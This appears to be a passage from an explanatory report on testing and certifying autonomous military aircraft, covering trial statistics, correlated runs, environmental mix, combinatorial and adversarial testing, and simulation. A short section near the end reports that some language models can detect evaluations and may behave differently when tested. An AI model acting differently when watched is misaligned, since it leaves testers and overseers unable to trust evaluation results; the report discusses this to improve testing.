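A related problem arises when logs record that a system failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers logs of mistakes by a driverless car's safety monitor that don't show whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. It finds that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For programme C, the equivalent is a log that records "failed" both when the aircraft missed the radar and when it attacked the bus beside it.

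### Ten runs in one sortie

So far we have treated the trials as independent, like rolls of a die. But getting an aircraft, its crew and a test range ready takes most of a day, so testers will want to run programme B several times per flight. Those runs are not independent, because they share the same morning light, camera calibration and arrangement of vehicles on the ground. In a flight of ten runs, for example, a camera that is slightly out of focus at take-off will be out of focus for all ten.

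Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect further reasons from earlier work on software why failures can cluster. The inputs that make a program fail are often close together, so a system that enters such a region tends to stay there. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Operating conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

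Suppose the testers fly 300 trials without a failure, as 30 sorties of 10 runs each. If the runs are independent, the 95% lower bound on reliability is about 99%. Now assume a correlation of 0.2 between any two runs in the same sortie, and none between sorties. If an aircraft with this correlation fails 10% of its runs overall, then after one failed run, any other run in that sortie has a 28% chance of failure. Survey statisticians' standard correction for this is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in a sortie and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 300 trials count as about 107, and the lower bound falls to about 97%.

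In terms of failures, the testers can now rule out a rate of about 3%, where they thought they had ruled out 1%. The correction is only approximate, particularly when there are no failures, but it gives a sense of scale:

| Assumed correlation within a sortie | 300 trials count as | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 207 | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 94.7% |
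| 1 | 30 | 90.5% |

In the bottom row, each sortie effectively counts as one trial. With a correlation of 0.2, the testers would need 84 sorties of ten runs to recover the original 99%. They could also fly the same 300 trials as 150 sorties of two, which would count as 250 trials, but the range would have to prepare for five times as many sorties.

Testers have to assume a value for the correlation because they cannot estimate it from failure-free data. To estimate it, they would check whether failures bunch together in some sorties, but three hundred passes include no failures to check. They have to base the 0.2 on other evidence, such as earlier tests in which the aircraft did fail, or failures of its components.

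Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also has some suspicion that the tests are positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's justifiable confidence in the claim rises for a while and then begins to fall, because a very long run of successes may mean that all the test cases were easy or that the test oracle was missing failures.

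The decline doesn't happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, but confidence still has a ceiling. By their formula, someone who is 70% confident that the system is faultless and 10% confident that the tests are positively correlated can never get beyond about 88%, however long testing lasts. Only another kind of evidence could distinguish a perfect system from perfectly correlated tests. They also found cases in which a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would. A failure at least shows that the tests are hard enough to cause one and that the oracle can detect it. Testers could get some of that reassurance deliberately by including a few runs that they know the aircraft should fail.

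These results describe the worst case consistent with the assessor's doubts, and a real assessor needn't be so suspicious. It would still be sensible for a certificate to give the number of sorties as well as trials, because "300 trials" and "300 trials in 30 sorties" may support quite different claims.

### A chain of subtasks

Dependence also affects what testers can conclude from the parts of a mission. To attack a radar in programme C, the aircraft has to cover the marked area, detect the radar, identify it, check that nothing else is close to it, and hit it. Small failure rates add up, as they did in the four-part search of programme B. If the aircraft succeeds at each subtask 98% of the time and failures are independent, it completes all five 0.98^5 of the time, or about 90%.

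The failures are seldom independent. Haze makes it harder to detect the radar, identify it and see a bus beside it, so those failures tend to happen on the same flights. For given subtask failure rates, this overlap makes the whole mission succeed more often than it would if the failures were independent. If all five subtasks failed on the same 2% of flights, the mission would succeed 98% of the time.

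Errors that pass down the chain have the opposite effect. Testers may have measured the 98% for identification using sharp, well-centred pictures. On a mission, the identification software receives the detection software's output, which may be a blurred shape at the edge of the frame. If each of the four later subtasks succeeds only 95% of the time on the inputs it gets during a mission, the mission succeeds about 80% of the time, even though each 98% was accurate for the inputs used in testing.

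Testing the subtasks separately can also take far more trials than flying complete missions. Showing 98% reliability in one subtask with 95% confidence takes 149 clean trials, or 745 for all five. Even then, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the testers are guaranteed only 75% confidence that all five hold at once. Raising that to 95% would take 99% confidence in each subtask, which requires 228 clean trials of each and 1,140 altogether. But 29 clean flights of the complete programme would show the 90% reliability stated on the certificate with 95% confidence, with no assumption about how the subtasks affect each other. Subtask tests may still be far cheaper per trial, because testers can run many of them on a bench.

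### Failures too rare to test for

Supporting a 90% claim takes dozens of flights, which is feasible for a military. Some claims about programme C would have to be much stricter. Suppose an authority wants to be 95% confident that the aircraft attacks the wrong object on fewer than one mission in 10,000. The rule for clean trials then requires 29,956 flights without a wrong attack. At ten flights a day, the test would last about eight years.

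Civil aviation faced this problem long ago, with much stricter requirements. The usual target for equipment whose failure could destroy an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this target is not unreasonably strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

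Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar target by testing. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would then take:

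| Copies of the system on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also far too few for a good estimate, so even more trials are needed. They write that test programmes for such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per hundred million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule for clean trials requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, concluded that the necessary distances range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would take tens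 and sometimes hundreds of years to drive. It argued that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

One reply is to count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list post about the RAND report, proposed counting all crashes, not only fatal ones, since seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. On his reading of the RAND figures, a million miles would then be enough for 95% confidence, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This works as long as crashes are fatal about as often for driverless cars as for cars with human drivers. For programme C, the equivalent might be to count every time the aircraft selects a wrong object, even if it breaks off before firing. Someone would then have to show how often a wrong selection leads to a wrong attack,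 and an enemy could change that proportion.

Another reply is that every assessor has some prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues reworked the 275 million miles with their conservative method. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles without a fatality. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, far more than RAND's method requires. So prior evidence can shorten the test considerably, but only for an assessor who has a lot of it. In a December 2025 mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers wrote that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence someone could justify beforehand.

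Butler and Finelli found an exception to their argument that may matter more for weapons than for the flight controls they considered. The required test durations are impossibly long partly because the software has to act so often. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its failure rate per input has to be tiny. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 1.3 years. They dismissed this exception for real-time systems, which can't be slowed down. The decision to fire in programme C is closer to the slow case, because it comes perhaps once in a mission, but a realistic trial of that decision takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

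Faster computers have made it practical to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, but argued that doubt then shifts to whether the equipment that runs the tests and the oracle that marks them are trustworthy. Other writers had commonly credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never proposed one, and thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a nuclear shutdown system and to a vast air traffic control network.

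In the same article, Littlewood and Strigini rejected two opposite responses to the problem. Some engineers, whom they respected, wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults and simply demand better practice. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, aviation was right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini thought the certifier should admit when the evidence supports only limited confidence, and leave society to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, took a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce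 risk.

The most useful way to get enough trials of a weapon may be to collect evidence during ordinary service. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends treating systems that are hard to certify rather like junior hospital doctors. The military would train the system in all its skills but let it use only the least risky ones in the field, under supervision. While it works, the system would record what it would have done with the riskier ones. The invented aircraft could fly programme B for a year and log each object it would have attacked under programme C. Analysts could then compare those choices with what was really there, and get thousands of trials of target selection without firing anything. These trials wouldn't cover the attack itself or how an enemy behaves once it knows the aircraft is armed. They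 also depend on someone finding out afterwards what each object was, which is hard in enemy territory.

Testing can readily establish most of what a commander wants to know about a weapon. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because safety from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while safety from the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. A few hundred flights can show whether programme C usually hits the radar, but not that it almost never hits anything else.

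### Curves that predict improvement

The trial counts above apply to an aircraft that stays the same throughout the test, but during development engineers fix each fault they find. If they restarted the count after every fix, they might never finish, so they often plot failures against testing time and fit a curve to the improvement. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends these reliability growth curves for autonomous systems. Testers can plot major failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions, and use the trend to estimate when the system will be good enough.

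Butler and Finelli worked through a simple standard model, the log-linear one. It assumes that every fix divides the failure probability by the same factor. They fitted it to a program from an earlier experiment, in which the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. With p as the failure probability at stage i, the fitted line was:

ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415i

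Each fix therefore cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was, and the line gives about 0.00006 for the seventh stage. But the line was already too optimistic at stage six, the last stage measured. It gives 0.00026 there, while the measured value was nearly three times higher, because the early fixes had reduced failures much more than the later ones.

Even if the line held indefinitely, the billion-hour target would still be impractical. According to the model, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

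Reliability commonly improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total running time was 6,380 units and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289. After the 130th, the total was 74,364 and the average was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers fix them first. The remaining faults each cause trouble very rarely. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

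Most growth models also assume that every fix works, or that the bad ones average out. But a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Retraining a vision system to recognise lorries under camouflage nets might make it more likely to mistake haystacks for lorries. A growth curve is therefore a better guide for a programme manager than for a certifier. Similarly, for driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues regard the trend in how often a human driver has to take over as valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A certifier could let the engineers use the curve to judge when the aircraft is ready, then freeze the design and start a new count of trials without failure.

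The curve also applies only to the environment where the testers collected the data. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that operating systems, for example, fail much more often at some sites than at others. When they wrote, a growth model fitted in one environment could not be used to predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook still lists this as a limitation of the method: "Most models do not account for environmental changes."

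This could happen with programme B. Suppose the engineers test over desert, and each month they find and fix whatever caused the most missed vehicles there, such as glare, dust or sand-coloured paint. The reliability curve climbs from 70% to 95%. Then the aircraft goes to a region of forests and villages, where the vehicles stand under trees and glare is hardly a problem. The engineers have fixed few of the faults that matter there, because the desert seldom triggered them. Reliability might start again near 70%, or lower, and the engineers can't tell which from the desert curve.

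## Testing a system whose behaviour depends on its surroundings

A reliability curve that reaches 95% over desert may be accurate for desert, but a certificate that lists "95%" without the test location is misleading.

### The mix behind an average

Suppose the invented aircraft completes programme B on 98% of missions over open ground. In clutter, meaning ground full of things that hide vehicles or look like them, such as trees, sheds and farm machinery, it succeeds on 70%. Open ground is safer to fly over and makes the results easier to check, so the testers fly 90% of their trials there. Their overall success rate is:

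0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95%

The aircraft then goes to a war in which 70% of its missions are in clutter:

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 70% = 78%

The aircraft has not changed, and the results were counted correctly. Flying more trials with the same mix of conditions would only make the testers more certain of the 95%. A commander who needs 90% will get it only if less than about 29% of the missions are flown in clutter.

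The mix of test conditions can even reverse a comparison. A rival aircraft might succeed on 99% of missions over open ground and 80% in clutter, beating the first aircraft in both. If its testers flew 70% of their trials in clutter, its overall score would be 86%. A buyer who compared only the overall scores, 95% and 86%, would choose the worse aircraft.

An average success rate can serve as a rating only if it is reported with the mix of conditions in which the weapon was tested. The certifier should also give a separate figure for each context, so that a commander can weight the figures to match the conditions of a particular war. This takes more trials, because each figure rests on only some of the flights. If only ten of a hundred flights were in clutter and seven of those succeeded, the testers can claim with 90% confidence only that reliability in clutter is at least about 45%.

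A rating for "clutter" is also an average, over orchards, villages and scrapyards. The certifier could rate each of these separately, and then rate orchards by season, but has to stop subdividing at some point.

### Too many combinations

Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that particular features make autonomous systems hard to test, rather than autonomy itself. These features include a huge number of possible situations, abrupt changes in response, and behaviour that emerges from interactions. In his view, an autonomous system with none of the features on his list poses no new assurance problem.

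An autonomous weapon could face too many combinations of conditions to test each one. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten weather factors, including humidity, cloud, sun angle and visibility. It adds factors for terrain, background objects, the enemy and friendly forces, and puts the number of possible combinations in the range of "billions to trillions". Twenty factors with three levels each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, and 26 would give about 2.5 trillion. At ten flights a day, testing each of the 3.5 billion once would take nearly a million years.

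Coverage of the envelope is different from code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. A few flights on a clear morning might run nearly every line of the aircraft's software and still cover almost none of its envelope.

### Small changes with large effects

Engineers have never been able to test every condition, so they have usually interpolated between the ones they tested. If an aircraft needs 600 metres to take off at 10°C and 700 metres at 30°C, it will need something in between at 20°C, because takeoff distance changes smoothly with temperature. Tate warns that testers can't assume this for autonomous systems, whose behaviour may change abruptly between two tested points. There may be no physical model that predicts a learned component's output.

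The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical driverless vehicle that stops at stop signs. Its vision component may have learned only that a certain shade of red means "stop", whatever the shape. The vehicle would then pass every test that used a normal sign, but it would also brake for anything else in the same red. Programme B could have a similar problem if every army lorry in its training set were the same green. The aircraft might find green lorries almost perfectly but miss the same lorries once they were painted grey, even though a human observer would have little trouble recognising them.

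Testers can sometimes find out what a component relies on. Tate describes an analysis of PilotNet, a neural network that NVIDIA built to steer a car from camera images. Researchers identified the pixels that most influenced the steering and found that the network almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicated what wasn't road. This is a reasonable way to stay on a road, but it suggests a further test on a desert track with no clear edge.

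Tate argues for this kind of analysis because testers need the right behaviour for the right reasons, and the reasons carry over to situations that nobody will test. It's a good argument, but influential pixels are only a clue to the reasons, so testers still have to try the steering on the track.

### Actions that change what comes next

The cheapest way to test new software is to run it on recordings of old flights. Testers can replay thousands of hours of video and score every output. This works when the outputs don't affect what the camera records next. In programme A the aircraft flies a set route, so new software for sharpening the photographs would have received much the same pictures as the old software.

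In programme B the aircraft chooses where to look. Suppose the old software flew straight past a barn and the new software would turn to look behind it. The recording from the old flight doesn't show the back of the barn, so the testers can judge whether turning was sensible but can't see what would have happened afterwards.

Recordings can also hide how errors build up. If the new software makes the right choice at 99 steps out of 100 on recorded flights, its error rate there is 1%, because the next frame always shows the view from the right place, even after a wrong choice. On a real flight, a wrong choice takes the aircraft somewhere the old one never went, where the view is unlike anything in the recordings. If it takes ten steps on average to recover, the aircraft will alternate between about 100 good steps and ten bad ones, and spend about 9% of its time off course.

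According to the Department of Defense, delay, noise or poor calibration in one part of a system can grow into problems throughout the rest. In the hypothetical aircraft, a half-second camera delay could seriously affect the software that keeps the camera pointed at a moving lorry, though it might not affect the software that recognises lorries.

People on the ground also react. A driver who hears the aircraft turn back may pull in under some trees. A recording can show only how drivers reacted to the path the old aircraft took, so testers need live interaction, either on a range with people driving the vehicles or in a realistic enough simulator.

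### Enemies who look for the untested case

A commander can probably accept a vision system that fails on one mission in a thousand because of a rare combination of haze and low sun. But an enemy can make such a rare failure common, as in the earlier example of the camouflage nets.

An enemy can find a way to defeat the aircraft without understanding its software. Suppose there are twenty cheap things to try, such as nets, mud, smoke and odd plywood shapes, and each has a 5% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who tried only one of the twenty, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of seeing the aircraft succeed.

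Testers also have poor information about what the enemy will do. The Department of Defense notes that no data exists on how adversaries would behave in a future war, and that they conceal their plans and mislead American observers. Even if testers can buy the right kind of lorry, they will have to guess where the enemy would park it.

### Several machines at once

Some faults appear only when several machines operate together. Two of the invented aircraft might search neighbouring areas, each with a rule to turn away if another aircraft comes within 500 metres. Whenever they reach the shared boundary at the same time, both turn back and leave a strip of ground on either side unsearched. Each aircraft would pass every trial in which it flew alone, and neither has broken its specification.

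Interactions within a group of systems can produce what engineers call emergent behaviour. The number of possible interactions rises quickly with the size of the group. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and the aircraft may come from manufacturers that never coordinated with each other. The Department of Defense guidebook says testers must check compatibility and teamwork between systems that different teams developed independently, including older systems with human operators.

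Sending several aircraft can also help less than expected. If three aircraft each succeed 70% of the time in clutter, and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed on 97% of missions. But three copies of the same vision system will tend to miss the same lorry under the same tree. If they always fail together, the figure stays at 70%.

A rating based on tests of one aircraft shouldn't cover a group. The operating envelope needs to state how many machines may work together and of which types, and testers have to fly that group.

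### Finding the conditions that matter

Testers have to list the possible conditions before they can choose among them, and Tate points out that they don't know all the factors that matter. Reviewing the design can help. The Department of Defense recommends a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which a team draws the chain of control, including people, software and machinery. For each command, the team considers what would happen if it were not given, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time.

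The guidebook cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes when a team of experts applied the method. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those processes had missed, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. In some cases the procedure for handing control between the person and the software was ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe. How many issues the team also missed is unknown.

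### Designed experiments

With a list of factors, testers can plan an experiment that varies several of them together. Suppose they fly programme B often enough in each of four contexts to get these success rates:

| | Light wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 99% | 97% |
| Clutter | 85% | 55% |

Strong wind lowers the aircraft's performance by two percentage points over open ground and by 30 in clutter. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. Testers who changed one factor at a time would have missed it. They would have measured the effect of wind over open ground (two points) and of clutter in light wind (14 points), added the two, and predicted 83% for clutter in strong wind, when the actual figure is 55%.

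Testers also mix up the order of the flights as far as they can. If all the windy flights happened in the afternoon, nobody could tell the effect of the wind from that of the lower sun. Testers can't control the wind, and the Department of Defense advises them to allow for such limits when they plan.

With a designed experiment, testers can estimate how much each tested factor matters, and which factors interact, using far fewer flights than an unplanned series would need. They can't estimate the effect of a factor that nobody varied or recorded. They can also miss problems that occur only between the tested levels. If the camera mount shakes badly only at around 14 knots, tests at 5 and 20 knots won't detect the problem.

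### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing gives up on trying every combination and settles for every small one. Take three factors with two levels each: day or night, open or wooded ground, and a clear or jammed radio link. There are eight combinations, but four flights cover every pair of settings:

1. Day, open ground, clear link.
2. Day, wooded ground, jammed link.
3. Night, open ground, jammed link.
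4. Night, wooded ground, clear link.

Every pair of settings, such as night and jamming, occurs together in at least one flight. If the aircraft always fails in jamming at night, it will fail on flight 3, but if it fails only at night over woods with the link jammed, all four flights will succeed.

Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array, and the number of tests it saves grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors at three levels make 59,049 (3^10) combinations. Results in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) imply that the smallest plan covering every pair has between 13 and 15 tests.

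The lower limit comes from a catalogue of all possible 12-test plans, which contains none for eight or more factors at three levels. The upper limit comes from a 45-test plan that Colbourn and colleagues constructed to cover every set of three settings for twelve such factors. For any one factor in that plan, at least one of its three levels must appear in 15 tests or fewer. Because the full plan covers every set of three settings, those tests must contain every pair of settings of the other eleven factors. Dropping one of the eleven leaves a plan of at most 15 tests for ten factors.

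Their constructions also show how the cost rises when testers want to cover larger sets:

| What the plan covers, for ten factors at three levels | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 13 to 15 |
| Every set of three settings | 45 or fewer |
| Every set of four settings | 183 or fewer |
| Every combination | 59,049 |

The exact minimum is generally unknown except for pairs of two-level factors, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

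Testers can justify stopping at combinations of three or four settings because most software faults seem to depend on no more than that. In LogiGear Magazine's figures for a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures. Combinations of two values caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90% in total. Nobody had yet found a fault that depended on a combination of seven values.

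An aircraft over a battlefield is harder to test this way than a web server. Web server software usually gives the same response to the same input, so one test of a bad pair of settings is enough to reveal the problem, but the aircraft may fail only some of the time. If jamming at night causes failure on 30% of flights, a single flight will miss the problem 70% of the time, and a plan of 15 tests includes each pair of settings fewer than two times on average. The settings are also crude, because "wooded" is a single level in the plan but covers many different kinds of woods.

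A covering array supports a claim about coverage, such as "the testers tried every pair of these settings at least once". The success rate over its tests doesn't estimate reliability in service, because rare conditions appear in the tests as often as common ones.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also use early results to choose where to test next. Tate describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The tool starts with simulations of the autonomy software and fits a statistical model to the results. The model uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts performance at untried settings from the results at nearby ones. The tool then looks for settings where performance changes steeply, since a small difference there may turn success into failure. The final test plan puts extra tests in those regions and spreads the others over the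 rest of the range.

This is a sensible use of limited flying time, but the technique works best when nearby settings usually give similar results. It could miss a small, isolated group of settings where the weapon fails if none of the early simulations tested settings close to them.

A search that finds failures also doesn't estimate how often they happen. Suppose the invented aircraft fails on half of missions when the sun is in a narrow band just above the horizon, and on 1% of missions otherwise. If the sun is in that band on 2% of missions, the true failure rate is about 2%. A search that discovers the band and does 400 of its 500 runs there will record about 200 failures in the band and one elsewhere, for a raw failure rate of 40%. Those failures show engineers what to fix, but a certificate that gave 40% as the failure rate would be too high by a factor of about 20.

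The certifier can recover the right figure by weighting each region by its share of real missions, as long as the runs within each region are a fair sample of it. They won't be if the search kept moving towards the worst cases inside the band. It is simpler to finish with a separate set of trials drawn at random from the conditions the aircraft is likely to meet. A search that finds no failures may still have missed some, because it used too few runs or tested the wrong conditions.

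### Limits, faults and attacks

Boundary tests deliberately put the aircraft in difficult conditions, around the limits of its envelope. If the proposed limit for programme B is a wind of 20 knots, testers fly at 18, 20 and 22 knots to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses. A collapse at 21 knots would be a good reason to set the limit lower, because wind forecasts aren't accurate to within one knot.

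The Department of Defense describes software that helps testers find where to run boundary tests. Some of it identifies outlying results, and some looks for regions where a model's output changes rapidly. Both kinds need models and simulations that represent the real system well enough. Boundary tests help testers decide where to draw the edge of the envelope, but they provide little evidence about typical missions, which mostly happen well inside it.

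Failure path testing checks what happens after something goes wrong. Testers might cut the radio link, fill the computer's memory or feed in nonsense data, then see whether the aircraft reports the fault and falls back to something safe. The results support a claim about the faults they tried. According to the guidebook, every path to failure is hard to map in a complex system, and some faults have no visible effect during the test.

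In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy. For programme C, the testers could give a team of soldiers two weeks, some plywood and a budget, and ask them to get the aircraft to attack the wrong target. If the team manages it even once, they have proved that it's possible, however many tests the aircraft passed before.

If testers fail to deceive the system, the result is much harder to interpret than if they succeed. The Department of Defense cautions that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not represent the real threat. The team may have lacked time or imagination, or known less about the aircraft than an enemy who had captured one. A certificate could therefore record how many people tried, for how long, and what they knew. For example, it could say "no successful attack by eight people in two weeks, with full access to the software" instead of "resistant to deception".

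### Performance outside the training conditions

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists sensitivity to training data among the special challenges of military AI. A vision system trained on pictures of lorries in summer may perform worse in snow. The drop in performance depends on the system and on the change in conditions, so testers have to measure it on the system they mean to certify.

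Testers can easily mismeasure the system's performance. The Department of Defense tells them to keep test data independent of training data, which is difficult with video. If engineers shuffle the frames from a flight and set aside a fifth for testing, most test frames will be nearly identical to a training frame from a fraction of a second earlier. The system can then score very well by recognising the particular field in the footage. Setting aside entire flights, and preferably entire places and seasons, gives a fairer result.

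A better design changes one condition while keeping the others fixed. The testers photograph the same twenty lorries in the same field, first uncovered and then under nets, and compare the system's scores. They can repeat this with snow, dusk or a new coat of paint. A commander would learn much more from a table showing how much the score fell with each change than from one score on a large mixed set of photographs.

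Even then, a loss measured on photographs may be a poor guide to the loss on missions. CNAS makes the related point that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations. Suppose the vision system misses 15% of the lorries in a set of photographs. On a mission, the aircraft gets three looks at each of ten lorries and succeeds only if it finds them all. If the misses are random and independent, it will overlook a given lorry on all three looks only 0.3% of the time, and succeed on about 97% of missions. If instead each lorry has a 15% chance of being a kind that the system can't see at all, the score on the photographs will be the same, but the aircraft will succeed on about 20% of missions.

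The difference would show up if testers recorded which lorries the system missed, as well as how many.

### Weapons that include a language model

Some frontier language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. A weapon might use such a model to interpret a commander's written orders or plan a search. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, good trial results may not carry over to missions, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Testers would want to make trials hard to tell from ordinary use and compare the results with logs from real missions.

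The evidence concerns language models and gives no reason to suspect the same of a missile's guidance or of a network that only sorts images into lorries and everything else. Such a network can still do well on a test range because the range resembles its training pictures, then do worse elsewhere. This is the ordinary problem of unfamiliar surroundings, and the tests already described can detect it.

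### How far a narrow envelope helps

Restricting a licence to a narrow range of conditions makes the number of combinations manageable. If the certifier fixes six of the ten factors, for instance by allowing only daylight, light wind and dry weather, the other four make 81 combinations, and testers could fly them all in nine days.

*An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022) shows where this approach is most promising. Lyon, a US Navy commander, considers autonomous air-to-air refuelling, as the Navy's 2021 summit did. He writes that a neural network has a "near-infinite input space", and that testing one by traditional methods would cost too much, take too long and still give an incomplete picture. He therefore drafts an operational design domain for the task, much like an envelope. Refuelling suits this well because the tanker is friendly, the hose and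 basket are standard equipment, and the Navy can decide when and where the aircraft meet.

Programme A is nearly as easy. In programme B, the certifier can still control a lot through the choice of mission, because the commander decides when and where it happens and can wait for the wind to drop.

Commanders may not want to wait for more testing, though. The Department of Defense gives the example of a satellite-navigated surveillance aircraft that was designed for a minor conflict but is then needed in a major one where satellite signals are unavailable. American crews have also found new uses for their weapons, such as attacking moving vehicles with a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings. Such improvisation has been valuable, but under a narrow envelope crews must wait until somebody has tested the new use.

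The enemy is a bigger problem for the narrow envelope. An enemy can't change the position of the sun or the shape of the hills, but can add smoke, nets, jamming and decoys within an hour, after the commander has checked that the area qualifies. Suppose programme B is certified at 98% over open ground with no nets, but the aircraft finds vehicles under nets on only 40% of missions. The success rate falls to 69% if the enemy uses nets half the time, and to 40% if the enemy reads the certificate and always uses them. Testers can't estimate how often the enemy will use nets, because the enemy hasn't decided yet.

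For conditions that the enemy controls, the certifier would do better to report the worst result among the countermeasures tested rather than the average, such as "at least 40% against nets, smoke or jamming, separately or together". Testers would have to try the combinations to justify "or together". The worst result will be lower than the average, but the enemy can't reduce it by switching from one listed countermeasure to another.

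Some measures also put the enemy at a disadvantage. A radar that stays switched off is harder to find, but it can't detect aircraft, so a commander might be content with that. The certifier could reasonably leave switched-off radars out of the envelope for programme C. A plywood decoy is cheap and has little drawback for the enemy, so the tests have to include it, along with whatever else the team of soldiers can think of.

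## Combining simulation, live trials and formal proof

In two weeks, eight soldiers with plywood can build more decoys than testers could fly against in every kind of light and wind. Testers can simulate most of those cases, fly a selection in live trials, and prove some properties of the software mathematically. A certifier will usually want all three, because each fails in different ways.

### Simulated missions

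In a fully simulated run, the aircraft, the ground, the weather and the enemy are all software. The Department of Defense advises testers to run the aircraft's real decision-making software inside the simulation where they can, since a simplified copy may make different decisions. It also prefers government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

Simulation lets testers try situations that are too dangerous for live trials. They can put a simulated bus beside the radar in programme C ten thousand times, varying the distance and angle, and nobody gets hurt if the aircraft attacks it. They can also repeat a run with only the haze changed.

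A million simulated one-hour missions would take one computer 114 years at normal speed, or a thousand computers about six weeks. Testers can speed up the simulated clock, but the department warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so a faster run may not represent how that software behaves.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the aircraft's real computer, and sometimes its radio or sensors, to a simulation. The computer receives simulated pictures, and its commands steer a simulated aircraft. This can reveal timing faults. Software that picks a route in a tenth of a second on an office computer may need half a second on the aircraft's own, which is also handling the radio. The test reveals little about how the camera performs in haze, because the pictures are simulated.

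Testers can also mix real and simulated elements in one trial, which the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people using simulated equipment. For programme C, the real aircraft might fly over empty desert while a soldier at a console operates a simulated radar and a computer controls fifty simulated lorries. The department recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

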